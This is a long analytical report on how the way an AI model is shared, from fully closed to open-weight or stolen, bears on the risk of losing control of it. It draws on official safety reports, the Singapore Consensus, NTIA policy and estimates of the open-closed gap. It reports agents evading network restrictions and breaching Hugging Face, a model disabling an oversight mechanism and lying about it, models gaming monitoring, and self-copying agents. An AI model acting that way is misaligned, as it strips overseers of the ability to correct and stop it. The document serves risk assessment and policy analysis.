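# How access to an AI model affects the risk of losing control of it: what official and expert assessments say

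## Loss of control and the different ways of giving access to a model

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, images, code or actions. Some developers keep a model to themselves, some sell the use of it over the internet, and some publish it for anyone to download. Governments and researchers who assess the dangers of advanced AI have to judge how much that choice matters. One of these dangers is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised this worry in the early days of computing. Official reviews now cover it, including the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments started after their first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023.

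### Two definitions

In the second edition of that report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (those able to do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Control means the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. A system that ignored its operators for an afternoon until an engineer cut the power would not meet the definition, because control was regained without extreme difficulty. The report's glossary is worded slightly more loosely, as "no clear path to regaining control", which would also cover a case where nobody yet knows how to regain control but doing so later turns out to be easy. Bengio and colleagues set aside passive loss of control, where people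 rely on AI for so many decisions that human control fades without any system resisting it.

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member expert body of the UN General Assembly, defined loss of control more broadly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Under its definition, people have lost control once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. This definition leaves out cost and permanence, and the word "reliably" broadens it further, since people may stop a system once without being able to count on doing so again.

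The breach of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, shows how much depends on the wording. The intruders were AI agents, systems that use tools and work through many steps with little human oversight. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, between May and July 2026 the agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, with no human directing the individual steps.

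The incident was not loss of control under the definition of Bengio and colleagues. People stopped the activity, and Scientific American described the disclosed damage, several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, as limited. Under the UN definition, it arguably was loss of control, at least for a time, because the network restrictions meant to constrain the agents failed. The Panel itself calls the incident only a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and adds that stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

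Others have interpreted the event more loosely. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, compared the breach with its own list of warning signs in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* and found a clear case of "unauthorized resource acquisition". 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, went further and wrote that "we are losing control of AI agents". News reports of the UN brief also differ. The Hindustan Times, in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, presented the definition as a practical threshold, while Global Issues, in *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), wrote of fears that humans will one day be unable to steer or stop AI. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing ways of giving access, because it depends on whether anybody could still regain control and what that would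 take.

### Capability, propensity and environment

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to combine for a loss of control: a system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have placed it in an environment where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. Yoshua Bengio gave nearly the same list in the UN Panel's press release: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so the match is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

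The relevant capabilities include a model's ability to act autonomously over long periods, deceive people, recognise a test, evade oversight, and copy itself to new computers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had seen most of these only in rudimentary form. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Models still seemed unable to operate autonomously for long periods, but that judgement was soon out of date. After the breach, OpenAI described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems when safeguards are insufficient.

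Propensity is harder to define. It is usually called misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users or society, and it can arise without anyone wanting it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because training had taught it to go there. The UN brief, as Common Dreams quoted it in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. A system that gives wrong answers out of ignorance improves as it becomes more competent, but one whose actions work together towards an unwanted goal may get worse, because better planning also serves that goal.

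The environment is what people use a system for, together with its technical and institutional surroundings. It covers how critical the setting is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Some researchers start with the environment. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research calls capability and propensity "intrinsic" factors and concentrates on the "extrinsic" ones, arguing that the role of the intrinsic factors is still poorly understood.

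Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider such outcomes implausible because they expect either that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People disagree about all three factors: future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave and where companies will deploy them. 80,000 Hours, which is among the more worried, thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The UN Panel gives no probability or date.

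The way a developer gives access to a model mainly affects the environment the model runs in. Copying a model from a company's servers to a stranger's computer changes who chooses its tools, who sets its permissions and whether anyone is watching, but not the model itself. Fine-tuning is the exception, because it alters the model and therefore how it tends to behave.

### From fully closed to fully open

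A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network, and they store what the model has learned. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, for instance to a minority language or to medical note-taking. It can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

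A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs, so developers build a system around it to make it useful. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Scaffolding is the software in such a system that lets a model plan ahead, use tools and act in the world, making it an agent. It expands both what the model can do and what it can access.

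Bengio and colleagues place the ways of sharing a model on a seven-step scale, adapted from earlier work by Rishi Bommasani. Two of the steps involve an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
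| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune the model without receiving its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also run the training code, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Use, change and share weights, data and code freely | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) |

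People usually call the first four levels "closed", though outsiders can use the model at three of them and even retrain it at one. Control changes most between the fine-tuning API and the open-weight model. With an API, customers send requests or training examples to a model that the developer runs on computers it controls, whereas with open weights they run the model themselves. The training data and code that come with the last two levels help people study and adapt a model, but they probably affect control much less than the weights do.

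The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concluded that uninhibited access to powerful models and their components significantly increases risk across a range of categories. It drew on working-group meetings, interviews and a survey of AI laboratories and researchers. The link between access and risk is more direct for misuse by people than for loss of control, because "access" has two meanings. The scale measures people's access to the model, but the environment factor also depends on the model's access to the world. A fully closed model with an internet connection and powerful permissions may have far more access to the world than an open-weight model on a student's laptop.

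Differences in capability also complicate the order. Developers tend to restrict access most tightly to their strongest models, so new dangerous capabilities usually appear first in closed models. Closed models have only a short lead. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported a UK government institute's estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

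### Internal use and stolen weights

The scale omits two conditions. The first is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. "Fully closed" means that outsiders have no access to the model, but it doesn't describe how the company's own staff and agents use it. They may be running it constantly, with tools and credentials no customer would get. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face are an example. According to the Hindustan Times, they were running in an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was a pre-release model. An assessment that looked only at public access would have placed that model at the safest step.

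Closed models can also be stolen. They cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and attract everyone from amateur hackers to governments. Bengio and colleagues compare stolen weights to open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations that a developer might build in before a planned release. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and has no reputation or customers to lose. As of December 2025, no one had publicly confirmed such a theft. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they expect some of the necessary defences, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years. An AI system with access to its developer's cloud infrastructure might also have the opportunity to copy out its own weights.

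### What a developer can still do

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has several ways to step in when something goes wrong:

- It can monitor the model, by screening what goes in and out, logging its actions, and reading the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer.
- It can patch the model or the software around it, and every user gets the fix at once.
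- It can revoke access, whether that means closing a customer's account or taking away an agent's credentials and permissions.
- It can withdraw the model from service altogether.
- It can halt a running system, by hand or through an automatic failsafe.

None of these controls is sure to work. Monitoring can become unreliable if a developer trains a system on the monitor's scores, since the system may learn to write a less honest chain of thought. People who supervise AI often trust it more than they should, and many decisions happen too fast for anyone to review. A developer can also have the controls but fail to use them in time. The UN brief, in the passages that Common Dreams quoted, found that the Hugging Face breach exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, even though the developer had all of these controls. OpenAI has since put more computing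 power into chain-of-thought monitoring to intervene faster.

All five depend on where the model runs. The developer keeps them for internal use, hosted access and both kinds of API, although it may know little about the tools a customer has connected. It loses them for stolen or downloaded copies, since nobody can recall weights after release.

### Misuse by people

Much of the argument about open models concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Bengio and colleagues put this under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. A criminal who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and sets it to break into banks has taken it out of its developer's control, but not out of "anyone's control", because the criminal can still direct it and switch it off. So evidence that people can easily strip an open model of its refusals is strong evidence about misuse,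 but weaker evidence about whether the model would act against whoever is running it.

Misuse can lead to loss of control when someone instructs a system to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues suggest several motives: malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or an emotional attachment so strong that a person wants to free a system from its restrictions on ethical grounds. They consider it very uncertain how common these motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems in this way. If someone succeeded, the misuse would become loss of control once even that person could no longer control the system. This would require a capable model and a person able to run it without its safeguards, but the model would not have to be misaligned at the start.

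## The International AI Safety Reports and the Singapore Consensus

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment of advanced AI. Both full editions cover loss of control and open-weight models in separate sections that hardly refer to each other. The report treats open weights mainly as a misuse problem. Researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 divided the subject in much the same way.

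### Mandate and authors

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit mandated the *International AI Safety Report*, and an interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, had contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition, published in February 2026, lists 29 nominating countries and the same three organisations. China had a nominee both times, while the United States had one in 2025, from its Department of Commerce, but not in 2026.

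Both editions present a few dozen writers' interpretation of the research, including the research on open weights, and do not state what governments think. The writers had full discretion over the text, which many people reviewed. The 2026 panel gave only technical feedback, and both editions avoid recommending policies.

### The two editions side by side

| | Loss of control, 2025 | Loss of control, 2026 | Open weights, 2025 | Open weights, 2026 |
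|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Absent, apart from a remark about a person "in possession of" a capable system | Absent | Mostly a misuse risk, with one cross-reference to loss of control | Mostly a misuse risk, with one cross-reference to loss of control |
| **Fine-tuning** | Absent | Absent | Attackers can tune a downloaded model for harm, and nobody can restrict this | Attackers can undo safety training, while others adapt models to useful tasks |
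| **Agents** | One of ten capabilities that could undermine control | Central, but not yet able to work alone for long | Absent | Absent |
| **Internal use** | Absent, though AI that develops other AI is among the ten capabilities | AI research appears as a sensitive place to deploy AI | Outsiders cannot misuse the model, and its flaws spread less | Appears only as the "fully closed" level of access |

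The 2025 International AI Safety Report named capability and propensity as the main factors behind loss of control. The 2026 edition added a third, the deployment environment. Its discussion of that factor covers what a system can reach and what it is permitted to do, such as connecting to a power grid or opening accounts online. The discussion does not mention the release of model weights, which lets anyone who downloads a model choose its deployment environment.

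The 2025 edition says that "a single motivated person in possession of a sufficiently capable AI system" might be able to cede control to it by telling it to resist interference and ignore any later requests, including the person's own. Downloading an open-weight model gives a person this kind of possession. The 2026 edition keeps the idea that someone might deliberately direct a system to undermine control, but drops the remark about possession.

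The open-weight sections of the 2025 and 2026 reports link to loss of control in a list of flaws that spread along with a model. The 2025 list included an ability to trick monitoring systems by having learned to "beat the test". In 2026 the wording changed to "model abilities to circumvent monitoring systems". Both lists refer to the section on loss of control, but neither loss-of-control section refers back to the open-weight section.

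That brief reference describes a plausible danger. Suppose a model has learned to behave well only when it detects monitoring. Its developer finds out and retrains it, but hundreds of businesses have already built agents on the earlier version. Those agents keep the fault, and each business has to notice it with whatever monitoring it has. Neither edition includes such an example or an estimate of how many downstream businesses monitor their agents.

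### Why a release cannot be undone

Bengio and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delist a model, which puts off many casual users because it is harder to find. But people who have already downloaded it can still run it or upload it elsewhere, so a determined person can still get a copy. Copies are also easy to move. According to the 2025 edition, Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open-weight models, fits on a USB stick.

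Delisting also doesn't affect copies already in use. The developer of an open model cannot patch those copies as it could a hosted model, so it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it. Products built on the old version inherit its faults, including weaknesses to adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to make a model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues add that it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when somebody else has modified the model.

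Because release is irreversible, a released model stays available, but that does not mean anyone has lost control of it. Loss of control would also require a running copy to escape or resist its operator. If that happened, the irreversibility would matter a great deal, because people would have to deal with each copy separately.

The 2025 edition offers a reassuring comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. The comparison shows that people can live with unwanted software they cannot eliminate. But an ordinary virus doesn't make new plans when someone blocks it, and the worry is that capable agents would.

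### The benefits of openness

Open weights let researchers, companies and countries that cannot afford to train a leading model study one and build on it. According to Bengio and colleagues, communities in low-resource regions could otherwise miss out on AI's benefits. Users can also run an open model on their own devices, without sending sensitive data to another company's servers. More people can examine the model, which makes it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, though this is not guaranteed. These benefits grow when the developer also publishes the training data and code.

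Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research on making models behave as intended (alignment) and on explaining how they work inside (interpretability) needs direct access to the weights, which an API alone does not provide. Openness could therefore reduce the risk of loss of control by helping outside researchers find misalignment or learn to correct it.

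Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement but leave out the condition about capability. This matters because their framework is about models near the frontier, which are the most likely to fail that condition. Concordia AI, an organisation working on AI safety and governance, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself releases open models.

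### Stolen weights

The comparison of stolen weights with open ones comes from a box in the 2026 edition's open-weight section. Bengio and colleagues note there that a thief may get a better model than the open ones, because closed models are on average more capable. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public promises. The box records no confirmed theft of weights but mentions other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. Companies may be unable to defend themselves alone, since they lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold.

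The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentions a different kind of leak, in which Llama 3.1 405B reportedly reached the public before Meta officially released it. The report concludes that safeguards designed for open models are worth having for closed models too, in case those leak. For example, a developer that never intends to publish its weights could still filter dangerous material out of the training data.

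The box concentrates on misuse. The possibility that an AI system might copy out its own weights appears in another chapter's section on loss of control. In both cases the weights end up on computers the developer doesn't control, but the cases differ in who directs the copy afterwards.

### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss which AI safety research matters most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) set out the results in July as a complement to the safety report. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several government safety institutes, all taking part as individuals.

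The priorities fall into seven policy areas. One covers open-weight models, and another combines loss of control with "oversight of automated frontier AI development". This grouping separates open-weight models from loss of control more sharply than either safety report does.

The stated concern about open weights is misuse that crosses borders and cannot be reversed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want developers to test what a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it to cause harm. They also call for better filtering of training data, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, ways to trace harmful models, and better preparation for attacks across society. None of these priorities is aimed at preventing a model from escaping its operator's control, although tracing would also help in that case.

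For loss of control, the focus shifts to how developers use AI internally. Developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight, and by 2026 they were using them throughout their organisations. AI systems now do some of the safety testing and supervision of other AI systems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that this can leave a developer unsure how its own oversight works, and call it a key risk factor for loss of control. They want safety tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, checks on the AI supervisors, and measures of how far AI research has been automated. They also want outside authorities to know about internal use once it crosses regulatory thresholds.

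In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report presented internal-only models as the ones outsiders couldn't misuse. Eighteen months later, experts associated internal-only models with loss of control more closely than models under any other access condition.

In its discussion of how to assess loss of control, the Singapore Consensus says that it could also result from people's deliberate decisions "to release highly agentic AI systems". It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already act with considerable autonomy, even earning cryptocurrency to pay for their own running. Some scientists now fear that agents could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

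A person can "release" an agent without publishing any weights, by running it on a company's hosted model, but the company can then cut the agent off. Elsewhere, though, the same authors report that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, are widely expected to spread, in some cases through open models. They also want researchers to keep monitoring systems of this strength in case they are used to run agents that can operate and attack entirely on their own.

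Together these passages describe a path from open weights to loss of control. A downloadable model gains strong hacking ability, somebody builds a self-supporting agent on it, and no developer can revoke the agent's access. The Consensus contains every step of this path but never connects them, and its list of priorities for open weights doesn't include the path.

### What has dated since February 2026

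Several statements in the 2026 safety report describe limits that AI systems have since passed.

| Statement by Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | What happened later | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot yet sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require, and they reliably fail on longer tasks | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without people directing the individual steps; agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Overtaken as a description of what agents can do |
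| Researchers have seen rudimentary control-undermining behaviour in laboratory settings, where models usually fail in basic ways or someone detects them | The same agents got round real network restrictions and compromised parts of two companies' systems | Overtaken, although people did detect and stop them |
| Models cannot reliably complete key steps of self-replication | The Singapore Consensus cites 2026 experiments on models that hack computers and copy themselves | Overtaken in experiments |
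| Leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones | The Singapore Consensus puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability | Still roughly right, but too loose to be useful |
| Current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control | The Hugging Face breach was a warning, but people regained control | Disputed |

The last row is the hardest to settle. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still wrote that current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control, but they cited the safety report, so they were largely repeating its earlier judgement. The breach does not refute that judgement under the strict definition, but it weakens the reasons for it, which relied heavily on agents being unable to keep working on their own.

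The argument that open-weight models are safe because they are weaker than closed models has to be reassessed every few months, because open models soon match the closed models they were compared with. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put the gap at less than one year in a November 2025 update and found it shrinking. If that holds, downloadable models will match the closed agents of spring 2026 by spring 2027 at the latest.

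### Is the division justified?

Only Tse and colleagues openly defend leaving loss of control out of their list of risks. They see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

The record of actual harm partly supports them. The International AI Safety Report update says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a form of misuse that is already happening. The Hugging Face breach, the clearest warning about loss of control so far, involved a developer's own agents and did not depend on published weights.

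But a lack of evidence means less when few people have looked for it. The 2025 safety report found little work on safeguards against people who deliberately give up control to an AI system, and the 2026 edition lists a lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap. Neither edition describes a study of what happens when many people run a capable agent without a developer monitoring it, though such a study would bear directly on the question.

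The framework is also inconsistent, because a developer following it would have to check an open model against a limit for loss of control, which its list of risks leaves out. Tse and colleagues adopt a set of "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from an earlier framework, and these include loss of control. They argue that open models need more cautious thresholds because most of the developer's controls disappear once it releases the weights. That reasoning applies to loss of control as much as to misuse.

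Fine-tuning is another reason to doubt a clean separation. The International AI Safety Report update describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them to write insecure code. The update treats this as a matter of attackers and safeguards, but the training also changed how the models tend to behave, which is one of the factors behind loss of control. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, so someone could cause such a change by accident. Customers of a fine-tuning API could cause it too, but the developer would still hold the altered model and could withdraw it.

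*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, takes the opposite view. It considers future systems that can obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. The paper argues that if people released such a system and it was also catastrophically dangerous, shutting it down "could prove extraordinarily difficult". It adds that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to do great harm. The argument is about what would happen if such a dangerous system existed, so it can be right even if Tse and colleagues are right about the evidence so far.

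The layout of the safety reports probably explains part of the division. In 2025 the open-weight section came at the end of the chapter on risks. In 2026 it moved to the chapter on risk management, further from the discussion of loss of control. The 2026 edition kept a shorter version of the sentence that connects the two subjects. Neither edition gives a reason for keeping them apart, though the writers would probably have given one if they had examined the connection and rejected it.

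Layout can't fully explain the division, because the Singapore Consensus makes the same division despite its different structure. But the groups behind these documents overlap, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement between separate groups would. Stephen Casper belonged to the writing groups of both safety reports, was a lead writer of the Consensus and commented on the framework by Tse and colleagues. Oskar Galeev was a lead writer of the Consensus and contributed to the framework. Brian Tse contributed to the framework and sat on the steering committee of the Consensus.

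The division reasonably describes where warning signs have appeared, with warning signs of misuse in open models and warning signs of loss of control in closed models inside companies. It works less well for judging whether people could regain control, which is the other half of the safety report's definition of loss of control. On that question, the irreversibility argument, which Bengio and colleagues apply mainly to misuse, applies equally to an agent that has escaped its operator.

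## Open weights in American and Chinese policy, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Secretary of Commerce to report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, did the work, gathering 332 public comments and holding two public events. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. The first serious test of this advice came two years later, when Chinese companies were publishing models only months behind the best American ones.

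### The models and risks NTIA examined

The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) that are useful for many purposes and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, public health or safety. A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to perform well at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

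- helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses for powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The order's definition already included the ability to escape control, but in its chapter on public safety, NTIA assessed only the first two abilities in that definition.

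NTIA saw two ways open weights could increase the risk from CBRN weapons. They give more people access to a capable model, including people who could neither build one nor trick a closed one into helping them. They also let people share altered copies without the developer knowing. NTIA nevertheless found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped more than information already on the internet. It added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest step, because producing the material also takes expertise and laboratory equipment.

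NTIA took a similar view of cyberattacks. Attackers could fine-tune an open model on their own hacking data, which costs far less than training a new one. But free attack tools had existed for years, and NTIA thought open models might only continue that trend. It expected the largest near-term effect on phishing, where attackers trick people into giving away passwords, and called the overall effect uncertain.

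### The marginal-risk test

NTIA judged all of this by marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

1. It is greater for open models than for comparable closed ones.
2. It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models and for technologies such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

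NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It wrote that governments should manage the risks of both, and it did not mean that anyone may publish an unsafe model as long as equally unsafe ones exist.

NTIA acknowledged a practical problem with the third condition. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction may appear only after a model's release, when it is too late for a restriction to affect that model.

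### Where loss of control comes in

NTIA's *Public Safety*, the web version of that chapter, mentions human control in its passage on the benefits of openness. Open models help outsiders study alignment, and NTIA gave the example of researchers using Meta's open model Llama 2 to study how human feedback shapes a model's behaviour. It then warned that openness could also let some developers ignore good safety practice, and that malicious actors could misuse models, "increasing challenges to effective human control over highly capable AI systems". Here NTIA attributes the difficulty to people and does not mention that a model might evade its operator without anyone wanting it to, a possibility the order's definition allows for.

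The marginal test would apply oddly to that possibility. Suppose a developer has trained a model that sometimes hides its actions from its supervisors. The model has this tendency whether the developer serves it online or publishes its weights, so the tendency does not count under the first condition. But the developer's ability to notice the behaviour and stop it differs between the two cases.

NTIA described that difference elsewhere in its report, though without connecting it to misaligned models. Its example of weights that nobody could withdraw was a model that the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. On this reading, open weights do add to the risk of losing control, almost entirely because the developer can no longer intervene. The size of this marginal risk depends on how often developers would have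 intervened in time.

### How small increases add up

Judging releases one at a time can miss their combined risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government puts the yearly chance of a major AI-enabled disaster at 2 per cent and allows any release that raises it by no more than one percentage point. Ten developers then publish ten models, each a little more capable than the last, and each adds half a point. Every release is allowed, but together they raise the chance to 7 per cent.

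All ten pass because the government compares each one with the world as the previous release left it. Together they raise the total by five points, five times what the government would have accepted from a single model. If the government had kept measuring from the original 2 per cent, it would have refused the third release, which brings the total increase to 1.5 points.

Defenders of the marginal test reply that the right baseline is what already exists. When the tenth developer asks for approval, the other nine models have already been released and can't be recalled. A refusal would prevent only half a point of risk, and everyone who would have used the tenth model would lose its benefits. Later models may also add less risk than earlier ones, since an attacker who already has nine suitable models gains little from another of about the same strength.

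The reply is convincing about the tenth model, but much less so about the rule a government should adopt before the first, when it can foresee more releases and still limit the total. A marginal test needs to be paired with a cumulative limit, and someone has to track the total against that limit.

NTIA considered the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence through research and audits, maintain risk indicators and thresholds, and restrict access or take other measures if the indicators justified it. One proposed warning sign was the capability of the best closed models, because open models would probably match them within months or years. NTIA also advised the government to measure how long that takes.

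### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot's own benchmark results placed it close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It did especially well at programming and ranked at or near the top in tests of multi-step work with tools. Agents need these skills, so the results are relevant to loss of control as well as misuse.

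Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people have the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts its files at about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes a setup that uses 64 or more specialised chips. NTIA observed in 2024 that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to take a model down have a better chance of working. Smaller open models run on a single server, but they are further behind the best closed ones.

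### How far open models are behind

The commenters NTIA consulted in 2024 disagreed about how far open models lag behind closed ones, according to a footnote in its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The Center for AI Policy estimated a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the gap was closing because an open model had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

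Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, has since measured the gap with a consistent method, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes. For each open model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well and counts the days between that model's release and the publication of the open model's weights. All scores come from one fixed version of a benchmark index, because newer versions use different tests.

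| Open model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

In these figures, the gap does not shrink steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was closer to the closed models of its day than Kimi K3 was two years later. The gap also grows by a day for every day without a new open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November 2026 and 93 days behind on December 3. The common figure of three months comes from the December number.

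Other measures give longer gaps. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from about six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The comparison included GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, partly because it seemed better at benchmarks than at practical work. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

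*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind where the test data is public, but eight to ten months behind where it is private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, intentionally or not, towards questions they have seen. If so, estimates from public benchmarks, perhaps including Raschka's, understate how far behind open models are.

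Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. There is reason to doubt that extrapolation, because open developers learn partly from the closed models they are following and can't overtake them just by copying. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

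The gap between open and closed models matters for loss of control because it is the time people have to learn from dangerous behaviour in a closed model before anyone can run an equally capable open one unsupervised. By December 2026 the best open model scored as well as a closed model from September, so it had probably overtaken the closed models that were publicly available when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. Public rankings do not cover the pre-release model that also took part.

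### The industry letter

American officials responded to Kimi K3 mainly by considering penalties for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which they suspected Chinese laboratories of using to copy American models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing sanctions, while members of Congress, alarmed by the OpenAI breach, proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. The sanctions concerned theft and competition. The kill switch was meant to address loss of control, but developers could not operate one on a model that other people had already downloaded.

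Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies published on July 24, opposes premature restrictions. About two dozen companies and groups signed at first. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later counted more than 70, and Microsoft puts the final number at more than 270. The signatories included Nvidia, Google, Meta and Amazon, as well as OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. Many of them sell chips, computing power or services that open models make more useful.

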